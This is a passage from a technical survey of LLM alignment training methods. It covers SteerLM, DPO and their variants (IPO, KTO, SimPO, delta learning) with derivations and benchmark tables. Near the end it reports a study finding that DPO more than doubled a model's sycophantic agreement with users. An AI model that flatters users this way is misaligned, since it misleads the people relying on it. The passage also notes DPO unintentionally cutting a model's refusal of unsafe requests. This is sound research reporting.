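The fourth step trains the model on its own output. Dong and colleagues listed every combination of tags in the training data with a quality of 9. For each training prompt, they drew combinations from this list at random and had the model write several responses. The attribute prediction model rated those responses, and the language model went through a second round of attribute-conditioned SFT on them, with the ratings they received as tags instead of the ones requested. If the model wrote a response of quality 6 when the prompt contained a 9, it trained on that response as a 6. Kumar and colleagues relabelled their agents' attempts in the same way, but SteerLM does this once, whereas they and Quark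 repeat the cycle.

All four steps use supervised learning, and the model generates text only between the two rounds of training. Developers can therefore run SteerLM with standard SFT software, whereas RLHF requires them to run the reward model and language model at the same time.

Dong and colleagues suggest limiting requests for toxic or violent text by letting users control only some attributes unless they can show an acceptable reason to control more. A company can enforce this rule if it runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who has downloaded the model can write any tags they like.

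### The original results

Dong and colleagues trained a 43-billion-parameter base model from their employer, NVIDIA, and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They tested both on the Vicuna benchmark, a set of 80 single-turn prompts that range from general knowledge to coding and role-play. They used GPT-4 to score each response and ChatGPT-3.5's side by side, from 1 to 10. They averaged the scores over both orders of presentation and expressed each model's total as a percentage of ChatGPT-3.5's.

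| Model | Score as % of ChatGPT-3.5's | Average response length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| SteerLM 43B | 104.2 | 1,906 |
| SteerLM 13B | 102.6 | 1,719 |
| Guanaco 65B | 102.4 | 1,648 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 100.0 | 1,193 |
| Vicuna 13B | 99.2 | 1,417 |
| LLaMA 30B RLHF | 94.2 | 1,219 |
| LLaMA 30B SFT | 93.2 | 1,280 |
| text-davinci-003 | 90.1 | 842 |

The table shows that SteerLM can produce a strong chat model, but it does not isolate the effect of the method. SteerLM 43B and LLaMA 30B RLHF have different base models, and SteerLM's training data included HH-RLHF as well as OpenAssistant. Only the two LLaMA 30B models are a matched pair, and the RLHF model scores just one point higher than the SFT model. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard it is to get RLHF to work well, but a weak RLHF model is also easier for SteerLM to beat.

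Response length is another problem. The three highest-scoring models also wrote the longest responses, the lowest-scoring model wrote the shortest, and the rank correlation between score and length across all eight models is 0.83. GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher, which could account for much of SteerLM's lead over ChatGPT-3.5 (8.20 against 7.87 out of 10 per response).

Dong and colleagues therefore also asked twelve volunteers, all with a university education and some coding background, to rank responses from SteerLM 43B, ChatGPT-3.5 and Guanaco 65B without knowing which model wrote each one. From these rankings, Dong and colleagues estimated that SteerLM would win 59% of comparisons with ChatGPT-3.5, compared with 66% based on GPT-4's scores. SteerLM came first with both the volunteers and GPT-4, but the 95% confidence intervals for its human rating (951 to 1126) and ChatGPT-3.5's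 (897 to 1070) overlap by more than 100 points.

The ablation, in which Dong and colleagues trained the same 43B model with different parts of the procedure, is better evidence about the method.

| Training of the 43B model | Score as % of ChatGPT-3.5's |
|---|---|
| All of OpenAssistant, without tags | 79.7 |
| With the human ratings as tags | 96.2 |
| The same, on only the 3,400 samples with the highest quality rating | 98.1 |
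| With tags from the attribute prediction model | 102.7 |
| With HH-RLHF and a small set of questions about the model's identity added | 103.7 |
| With a second round on the model's own responses | 104.2 |

Adding tags raised the score by 16.5 points, far more than any other change in the ablation. But the model without tags was a weak baseline because it had learned to imitate OpenAssistant's poor responses as well as its good ones. A fairer baseline would be a model trained without tags on only the best responses, which the ablation doesn't include. The closest run used 3,400 top-quality samples, so its quality tag was always at the maximum and carried no information. That run beat the one on all of the data, so filtering worked slightly better than conditioning when the ratings were raw human ones.

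Dong and colleagues calculate that predicted tags raised the score by 4.6 points, counting from the 3,400-sample run. If the run with predicted tags used all of OpenAssistant, as the final model did, the gain on the same data is 6.5 points, from 96.2 to 102.7. Either way, consistent labels seem to matter a great deal when the model learns from responses of every quality.

The last two gains, of 1.0 and 0.5 points, are too small to rely on. GPT-4's scores varied by only about 0.2% when it regraded the same responses, but that figure doesn't include the variation from using a different 80 prompts or retraining the model.

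### HelpSteer and Llama 2 70B

Wang, Dong and colleagues collected the HelpSteer ratings in response to problems with the first SteerLM models. Some of those models' responses were inaccurate, incoherent, too simple or too long. The models also did poorly on tasks such as summarisation and information extraction, which require a long reference text in the prompt. OpenAssistant's volunteers had written few prompts of that kind. For HelpSteer, the team gathered 10,459 prompts with more of these tasks, generated four responses to each with a 43B model, and had about 200 annotators in the United States rate the responses from 0 to 4 on the five attributes.

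They also simplified the procedure. The attribute prediction model, now built on Llama 2 13B, outputs numbers directly instead of writing them as text. It predicts nine attributes, five from HelpSteer and four from OpenAssistant. They dropped the second round of training because it had brought minimal gains. The language model, Llama 2 70B, trained only on OpenAssistant conversations, so HelpSteer affected it only through the tags. When using the model, they set creativity, humour and toxicity to 0 and every other tag to 4.

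The baselines all use Llama 2 70B too, so this is a better comparison than the one on the Vicuna prompts. TruthfulQA, in the third column, measures how much probability a model assigns to true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | Average response length (characters) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | 7.54 | 0.561 | 1,193 | 1,536 |
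| RLHF on HH-RLHF | 7.21 | 0.504 | 832 | 7,168 |
| DPO on OpenAssistant | 6.98 | 0.502 | 835 | 1,024 |
| DPO on HH-RLHF | 6.94 | 0.502 | 788 | 2,048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 6.86 | 0.528 | 1,351 | not published |
| SFT on OpenAssistant | 6.29 | 0.493 | 604 | 1,024 |

Meta trained Llama 2 70B Chat with RLHF on 1.4 million private comparisons. Twelve volunteers preferred SteerLM's responses to that model's in 57.5% of comparisons, and to a separate RLHF baseline's in 62.9%.

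None of the baselines used the HelpSteer ratings, however, so the table compares data as well as methods. An ablation by Wang, Dong and colleagues helps to separate the two. With only OpenAssistant's attributes as tags, SteerLM scored 6.90 on MT-Bench, while DPO on OpenAssistant scored 6.98. Their responses averaged 825 and 835 characters respectively. SteerLM still led DPO on TruthfulQA (0.539 against 0.502), but no longer on MT-Bench. The better ratings, rather than the use of tags, appear to explain most of SteerLM's original lead on MT-Bench, and DPO might have gained from them as well.

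Removing any one of the five HelpSteer attributes lowered the MT-Bench score by at least 0.37. Removing correctness lowered it most, to 6.92, which is almost as low as the score with none of the five. Removing helpfulness raised the TruthfulQA score from 0.561 to 0.575, which suggests that requesting maximum helpfulness slightly reduces accuracy. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so the order of the smaller effects is uncertain.

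NVIDIA released the model publicly. Its model card, *Llama2-70B-SteerLM-Chat*, breaks the 7.54 score down by category. The scores range from 9.7 on humanities questions to 4.75 on coding and 4.55 on mathematics.

### SteerLM 2.0

Attribute-conditioned SFT does not check whether the model's output matches the tags in the prompt. The loss measures how well the model predicts responses already in the dataset, and a model can lower it by learning facts, grammar and style while the tags have only a weak effect. SteerLM's fourth step rates the model's own responses but then trains the model on them labeled with the ratings they received, so a response that misses the requested values incurs no penalty. *HelpSteer2* introduces SteerLM 2.0 to correct this.

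The new method begins by writing down the distribution that a perfect SteerLM model would follow:

P(y|a,x) ∝ P(a|x,y) · P(y|x).

This is the Bayes formula again, but now a developer can compute both factors for any given response. P(y|x) is the probability that an ordinary SFT model gives to the response, and P(a|x,y) is the attribute model's estimate of the probability that the response would earn the requested tags.

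The attribute model used in *HelpSteer2* returns a single number for each attribute, such as 3.5 for helpfulness, which the method first converts into probabilities for the values 0 to 4. It rescales the number to r, between 0 and 1, and uses a Beta distribution (a bell-like curve on the interval from 0 to 1) with parameters 24r and 24 − 24r. The probability of each value is the area under the curve over that value's part of the interval. The parameters sum to 24, which makes the spread similar to that of the human ratings. If the five values divide the interval equally, a response rated 3.5 has an 87% chance of counting as a 4, a response rated 3 has a 31% chance, and one rated 2 has a chance of less than 0.1%.

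SteerLM 2.0 trains a model Q_θ(y|a,x) to minimise KL(P(·|a,x) ‖ Q_θ(·|a,x)). Apart from a constant, this is the average of −log Q_θ(y|a,x) over responses drawn from P. With a collection of such responses, the developer could simply run SFT on them. Nobody has such a collection, so the developer samples responses y_1, …, y_n from the original SteerLM model, Q′, and gives each one a weight:

w_i = P(a|x,y_i) · P(y_i|x) / Q′(y_i|a,x).

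Dividing by Q′ corrects for the responses that Q′ produces more often, or less often, than P would. A second quantity, b_i = Q_θ(y_i|a,x) / Q′(y_i|a,x), records how far the model in training has already moved. After dividing the weights by their total to get w′_i, and the b_i by theirs to get b′_i, the gradient of the loss is approximately

−Σ_i (w′_i − b′_i) ∇ log Q_θ(y_i|a,x).

Training therefore raises the probability of a response when w′_i is larger than b′_i and lowers it when w′_i is smaller. The model stops changing once the two are equal for every response.

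Suppose the requested helpfulness is 4 and the attribute model rates three sampled responses 3.5, 3 and 2. If the ratio of P(y|x) to Q′ is the same for all three, the w′_i are 0.74, 0.26 and almost zero. Training starts with Q_θ equal to Q′, so each b′_i is one third. The first response becomes more probable, the second slightly less probable and the third much less probable. The original SteerLM would have treated all three as correct examples of their own ratings.

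The gradient above is the gradient of KL(w′ ‖ b′), which compares two sets of proportions over the sampled responses. In this respect, SteerLM 2.0 is closer to InfoNCA than to the original SteerLM, because InfoNCA also fits the relative probabilities of several responses to their scores.

The target is also close to that of RLHF. For a fixed set of tags, P(y|x)·P(a|x,y) has the form π_ref·exp(r/α), where π_ref is the SFT model, the reward r is log P(a|x,y), and α is 1. SteerLM 2.0 then amounts to maximising the log-probability of receiving those tags, with the usual penalty for moving away from the SFT model. *HelpSteer2* used one fixed set of tags. It sampled ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, in two rounds, always requesting 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. This training therefore enforced only one combination of tags, although in theory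 the method should cover many.

Two rounds raised the MT-Bench score from 8.17 with plain SteerLM to 8.28, while scores on Arena-Hard and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 stayed level or fell slightly. These benchmarks measure overall quality, not whether the model's responses match its tags more closely.

### Other ways to state a request

A user may request a combination of attributes that no response can have. Wang, Lin and colleagues give the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. A few words cannot summarise the play well, so the training data contain nothing like such a response, and SteerLM's output is unpredictable.

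Directional Preference Alignment conditions the model on a direction instead of a set of target values. The user specifies the weight of each attribute in a vector v of length 1, and a response's score is the weighted sum of its ratings. With v = (0.8, −0.6) for helpfulness and verbosity, a response rated 70 and 60 out of 100 scores 20, while a shorter one rated 60 and 40 scores 24. With v = (1, 0), the longer response scores higher. Every direction has a highest-scoring response, so users cannot make an impossible request.

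Each round of training has two steps. First, the current model writes 16 responses for each of five random directions per prompt, and a reward model selects the response that scores highest for each direction. Second, SFT trains the model on the selected responses, with the direction in the system prompt. Wang, Lin and colleagues ran four rounds on Mistral-7B with UltraFeedback prompts, using only directions that ignored or penalised verbosity. An ordinary SFT model cannot respond to directions, so they used a SteerLM model to write the first round's responses.

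When scored with the paper's own reward model, the resulting model offered a better trade-off between helpfulness and verbosity than either SteerLM or Zephyr, a DPO model with the same SFT starting point. But the same reward model had been used to select the training responses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the model still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. SteerLM was also trained for one round on fixed data, while the new model had four rounds of training on fresh samples, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether directions themselves help.

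*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) keeps target values in the prompt but calculates them from the user's priorities. It takes scores from several reward models, rescales each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and writes them into the prompt for conditional SFT. Responses that score high on every reward are rare in the data, so a second stage generates more of them. In this stage, the model receives the maximum target for every reward except one, which gets a random target. A filter then discards any response that falls below a threshold on every reward. The model trains on the remaining responses and on original examples that pass the same filter.

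At inference, the user gives each of N rewards a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A reward with a weight of at least 1/N gets the highest value in the data as its target. A reward with a smaller weight w gets a target that is a fraction N·w of the way from the lowest value to the highest. For two rewards weighted 0.8 and 0.2, the targets are the maximum for the first and 40% of the range for the second. Setting each target equal to its weight would give 80% and 20% of the range, which sacrifices quality on both. The targets don't depend on the prompt, so they can be out of reach for some prompts. Yang and colleagues report better trade-offs than reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of the rewards, using about 10% of the GPU-hours.

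*Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) moves the request out of the prompt and conditions the model on weights for the different rewards. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), the method feeds these weights into the attention layers. A version of the paper titled *Conditioned Language Policy* describes the training as reward-based, combining multi-task learning with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which updates only a small share of a model's parameters. One model then covers the whole range of trade-offs between the rewards. Kumar and colleagues succeeded in feeding the target score into the intermediate layers, which gives some reason to expect that feeding in reward weights will also work.

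| Method | What the user specifies | Where it enters the model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | A value for each attribute | Prompt | SFT on tagged responses, including some of the model's own |
| SteerLM 2.0 | A value for each attribute | Prompt | Weighted updates on sampled responses |
| Directional Preference Alignment | A direction, which can penalise an attribute | System prompt | Repeated SFT on the best of 16 samples |
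| Rewards-in-Context | Weights, which a formula turns into target scores | Prompt | SFT on scored responses, then on filtered samples |
| Conditional Language Policy | Weights | Attention layers | Reward-based fine-tuning |

Researchers are still developing methods of this kind. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* adapts them so that users can set how cautious a model is.

### SteerLM's use at NVIDIA

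In 2024 SteerLM was one of several training methods NVIDIA used. Most of the responses in *HelpSteer2* came from internal models trained with SFT, SteerLM, RLHF or DPO, and the researchers sometimes gave the SteerLM models random tags to make the responses more varied.

The documentation for NeMo 2.0, NVIDIA's software for training models, still includes a tutorial for the company's newer method, *SteerLM 2.0*. Developers following it store three log-probabilities with every sampled response, one each from the attribute model, the SFT model and the original SteerLM model, so that training can compute the weights without calling those models again. The tutorial is evidence that NVIDIA kept the method available to outside developers, but it does not show whether NVIDIA trained any of its own 2025 or 2026 models with SteerLM.

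## Learning from pairs: DPO and its variants

SteerLM's ratings depend on annotators sharing a scale, but comparisons don't. One annotator may give most responses a 7 and another a 4, yet both can say which of two responses is better. Rafailov and colleagues add that relative judgements are often easier to collect than examples written by experts.

DPO also requires only the preference pairs, the model and a frozen copy of it to serve as π_ref. Developers don't train a separate reward model, and nobody has to choose a target score or tag when using the trained model.

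### From comparisons to a loss

The derivation starts with the Bradley–Terry model. With r for a response's hidden score, the probability that a person prefers y_w to y_l is

p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = exp(r(x,y_w)) / [exp(r(x,y_w)) + exp(r(x,y_l))] = σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three points gives 95%.

RLHF would now fit a reward model to the comparisons and train the language model against it. DPO skips this step by using the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which (with β in place of α) is π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the best policy:

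r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

This equation still contains the impractical Z(x). But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. When one score is subtracted from the other, the two β log Z(x) terms cancel:

r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

The last step puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, replaces π* with the model in training, π_θ, and looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. The loss for one pair is

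−log σ(r_θ(x,y_w) − r_θ(x,y_l)), with r_θ(x,y) = β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The DPO loss has the same form as the loss for a reward model, except that the language model's implicit reward replaces the reward model's output.

Dropping Z(x) loses no generality, because reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every family of reward functions related in this way includes one of the form β log(π/π_ref). *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and RLHF share an optimum even when real preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided that some finite reward function fits the comparisons best. That condition often fails in practice, for reasons given below.

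### What one update does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β · σ(r_θ(x,y_l) − r_θ(x,y_w)) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)].

The bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front sets the size of the step. It is close to 1 when the rejected response has a much higher implicit reward than the chosen one, one half when the two rewards are equal, and close to 0 when the chosen response has a much higher reward. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could cause the model to degenerate.

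β determines how far the model has to move. For the loss to reach the level at which the model predicts a choice with 90% confidence, the implicit rewards must differ by about 2.2. At β = 0.1 the log-ratios must then differ by 22, so the chosen response has to become about 3.5 billion times more probable relative to the rejected one. This sounds enormous, but if the whole change fell on a chosen response of 200 tokens, it would need only about 12% more probability per token.

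In the running example, pairing the best response (A, scored 9) with a random other response makes B (scored 8) the rejected response one time in three. The implicit rewards are all zero when training starts, so DPO initially gives the pair the same weight whether the rejected response is B or D (scored 1). Rejecting B does more harm, because a well-trained model already writes responses like B and seldom writes ones like D. Chen and colleagues criticise this way of building pairs because it discards every score and half of the responses.

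Repeated comparisons of the same pair carry information about the size of the gap, because people disagree more when the gap is small. If the scores were on the Bradley–Terry scale and a hundred people compared A with B, about 73 would choose A, whereas almost all of them would choose A over D. A model trained on all of those votes would learn a gap of one point in the first case and eight in the second. UltraFeedback lacks this information because it has a single judge, who gives one verdict per pair.

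Developers can also choose better pairs. Pairing the best response with the worst gives A over D and never penalises B. Other methods change the loss to depend directly on the score gap.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2 Large had to write positive continuations of film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the preferences, so the researchers knew the true reward. They compared reward against KL divergence from the reference model across 22 training runs with different methods and settings. DPO gave the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly, although both methods optimise the same objective. This is the cleanest of the three tests, but the texts were short and the goal was simple.

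The second task was to summarise Reddit posts with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). At high temperatures, PPO's results fell towards those of the untrained model, while DPO's were much steadier. On news articles, which neither model was trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

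People also compared DPO and PPO summaries directly and preferred DPO's 58% of the time. With 272 respondents, sampling error alone is around six points either way. When GPT-4 judged the same comparison, DPO won 47% of the time with a prompt about which summary was better, and 54% with a prompt that also mentioned concision. DPO's lead over PPO on this task was probably real but small.

The third task, single-turn dialogue, used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses GPT-4 preferred to the chosen responses in the dataset. It did about as well as sampling 128 responses and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. The researchers had no good RLHF model for comparison, since the public PPO model they tried did no better than the base model. The experiments showed that DPO could replace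 a more complicated procedure on modest tasks, but left open whether it would do so for large models.

### Near-certain preferences and IPO

If everyone prefers y_w to y_l, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite gap between their scores. The optimal policy then gives y_l zero probability for any β, so the penalty for moving away from π_ref has no effect. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this is a practical problem because most preference datasets record one verdict per pair. A response that 80% of people would prefer looks like one that everyone prefers, and no finite reward function fits such data best.

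RLHF has some accidental protection because, in practice, developers regularise the reward model. This keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty can still counteract them. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model to regularise.

Their answer is identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

[log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2τ)]².

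Here τ serves the same purpose as β. The gap has a fixed target, and the loss rises again if the model overshoots it. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so training stops when the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's has grown about 148-fold. If there are only two possible responses, equally probable at first, and everyone prefers the same one, DPO drives its probability to 100%. IPO raises it to 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1.

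The paper's tests are toy problems with a handful of actions and no language model. In one, with three actions and three consistent comparisons, DPO ended up choosing the winning action every time, however strong the regularisation, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy. The theory is convincing, but the problem may be much milder in practice because a language model shares its parameters across many prompts and developers stop training early. *WildTrace* (2026), which reran the training of the open model Olmo 3, used one pass over the preference data and a learning rate eighty times smaller than in SFT.

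Like DPO, IPO ignores score gaps, because its target is the same for A over B as for A over D. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can reach zero IPO loss and still assign the rejected response a higher probability. This happens if π_ref favoured the rejected response by a factor larger than the target, which is 148 in the example above. Two responses of different lengths can easily differ by more than that, because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls only the ratio between the two probabilities, so both can drift far from where they started.

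### When the chosen response becomes less probable

In many DPO runs, the probability of the chosen response falls. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. For example, the loss is 0.31 whether those rewards are +0.5 and −0.5 or −0.2 and −1.2, since the difference is 1 in both cases. In the second case, with β = 0.1, the chosen response has dropped to about 14% of its original probability. The rejected response has dropped much further, and the lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair.

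A fall in the chosen response's probability is sometimes correct. Under π*, the probability of a response changes by a factor of exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x), which is greater than 1 only if the response scores above a weighted average of the scores of the reference model's responses. If C is preferred to D, but the model usually writes something better than C, the best policy gives C less probability than before. A fall is worrying when the chosen response was good, or when the probability moves to something worse.

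Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that DPO can shift probability from the chosen response to one with the opposite meaning. They gave three small models a statement and asked for a one-word reply on whether they agreed with it. After a round of SFT on the chosen words, they ran DPO on a single prompt with one chosen and one rejected word. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the largest drop in the probability of "No" was from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When "Yes" was the chosen word and "No" the rejected one, "Yes" also lost probability, but the words that gained were harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

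Earlier researchers had blamed limited model capacity or interference between training examples, but neither can explain a result with one prompt and one-word answers. Razin and colleagues trace the result to the way a model represents words. Each word has a vector, and the model assigns higher probability to words whose vectors align more closely with its internal state. Training on "No" over "Never" moves that state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Because the two words mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction removes most of what they share, including the negative meaning. The remainder can align better with "Yes" than with "No".

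For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES), that measures how similar the two responses in a pair are in the model's internal states. Pairs with a high CHES score contributed most to the fall in the probability of preferred responses. This matters for safety training, where a pair may consist of two differently worded refusals. When they used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a set of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

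*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that, after DPO, chosen and rejected responses in held-out test data also became much less probable.

A common remedy is to add an SFT term, −λ log π_θ(y_w|x), which raises the loss whenever the chosen response becomes less probable. Razin and colleagues' analysis confirms that this helps, but in their refusal experiments, removing pairs with high CHES scores worked better. IPO did not fix the problem in their one-word tests. NCA fits each response's own probability instead of the difference between the two.

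### Judgements that do not come in pairs

A company may have millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, but DPO cannot use them if each is on a response to a different prompt. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), introduced in *KTO* (2024), needs only a label for each response, desirable or undesirable. It is named after the psychologists behind prospect theory, which holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which applies KTO to image generators, gives the example of a person valuing a sum of money relative to their current wealth.

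In KTO the reference point, z, is β times the average KL divergence between the trained model and π_ref. The loss is

λ_w · [1 − σ(r_θ(x,y) − z)] for a desirable response, and
λ_l · [1 − σ(z − r_θ(x,y))] for an undesirable one.

Training pushes the implicit reward of desirable responses above z and that of undesirable ones below it. The two weights, λ_w and λ_l, let a developer compensate when one label is far more common than the other. *MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to make reasoning models more factually accurate, lists this tolerance of unbalanced labels among KTO's advantages. Each curve also flattens at both ends, so a response labeled "desirable" has little influence if the model assigns it a very low probability. This protects against wrong labels, but the model also learns little from the hardest correctly labeled responses.

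In the running example, a developer could label A and B desirable and C and D undesirable, so that B never counts as a bad response. But someone must decide where to draw the line between the two labels, which again requires the kind of shared scale that comparisons avoid, though this one has only two points.

*KTO* reports results as good as or better than those of preference-based methods. It also concludes that no loss is best in every setting.

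### SimPO and a comparison of the variants

DPO's implicit reward measures change relative to π_ref, but when the model is in use it generates text from its own probabilities alone. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that these two measures often disagree. Among UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO model's implicit reward ranked correctly, almost half had a chosen response with a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one. SimPO therefore uses this average, multiplied by β, as the implicit reward and drops the reference model:

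−log σ( (β/|y_w|)·log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|)·log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ ),

where |y| is the number of tokens and γ is a margin by which the chosen response must win. Dividing by length is essential. Without it, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% in one setup, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. A larger γ improves results up to a point but also lowers the probability of chosen responses. Dropping π_ref cuts training time by about 20% and memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. It also removes the formal limit on how far the model can move, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the text degenerates, though they did not see this with careful tuning.

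Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately and compared them in four setups. In the two "Base" setups, they ran SFT on an untuned model and then trained it on UltraFeedback pairs. In the two "Instruct" setups, they started from a finished chat model and had it write five new responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. They then used a small ranking model to pick the best and worst responses, which formed the pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

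| Method | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Base | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

DPO beat IPO and KTO in every column. On Arena-Hard the order was less regular, and IPO and KTO each beat DPO once. These results suggest that the theoretical flaw IPO corrects does little harm at this scale, or that the correction does more harm than good. The comparison is less fair to KTO, whose main advantage is that it can use data the other methods cannot. SimPO's own developers reported its lead, which would be stronger evidence if others had reproduced it. Their finding that many variants have no advantage over well-tuned DPO is easier to trust, because they had no stake in those methods.

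### Learning from two weak responses

SFT teaches a model to imitate, so it helps only if the training responses are better than what the model already writes. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that preference pairs don't have this limit. If one weak response is better than another, a stronger model can learn from the difference and end up writing better responses than either.

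The first test used bold section headings because they are easy to count. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 per response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, while DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1. DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on both sides left it almost unchanged, so the effect depended on the direction of the difference.

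The next experiment tested general quality. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the same responses lowered it to 62.7. The gain is small, but the training data contained no responses better than the model's own.

The largest experiment used Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe for Llama 3 models. Its preference data come from strong models, with GPT-4o as the judge, and annotation cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from a smaller one, without using a judge.

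| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several strong models | 63.0 |

All figures are averages over the same eleven benchmarks. The difference between the last two rows is too small to mean much, but even a match is remarkable given the much weaker supervision. Choosing by model size also worked well in place of a judge, matching GPT-4o's choice on 80.5% of the pairs.

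Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models, with GPT-4o scoring response quality from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average score gap between paired responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Developers should therefore consider score gaps when choosing pairs, even though the DPO loss ignores them. Razin and colleagues also found that pairs of similar responses do the most harm. Both results are reasons to avoid pairs such as A over B.

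Two datasets made the 8-billion-parameter model worse. One paired responses from Qwen 72B with responses from Qwen 32B, and the other paired them with responses from Qwen 14B. Both the chosen and rejected responses became less probable during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour, because both responses were far better than anything it could write.

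They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Here a model is a direction in space, and the closer it points to the true direction, the more accurate it is. Training a student to prefer one teacher's labels to another's moves it along the difference between the teachers' directions. If the preferred teacher is more accurate, this difference always has a component towards the true direction, however poor both teachers are. It also has a component made up of the teachers' errors, but in a space with many dimensions those errors rarely line up with the student's own. The student therefore improves for a while, then starts to pick up the teachers' errors if training continues too long.

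The proof assumes that the errors are unrelated, which may not hold for language models trained on much the same text. The experiment with headings also shows a risk of training on differences. The model reached 81 headings, more than anyone wanted, and had begun to turn nearly every word into one. A model trained this way can go far past any example it has seen, and it does so for every trait that separates the two sources, including unwanted ones.

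### DPO in current training recipes

The Allen Institute for AI soon used delta learning to train Olmo 3, a major open model. Its DPO stage includes 125,000 pairs in which a response from Qwen3-32B is chosen over one from Qwen3-0.6B. Another 125,000 pairs come from a GPT judge, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). The same study found that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO, and that later training did not undo this. The rate was higher after training on the delta pairs alone than on the judged pairs alone, as one would expect if the large model differs from the small one in more than quality.

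*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a three-stage recipe: SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. It reports the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's scores after each stage, which show what DPO contributes.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
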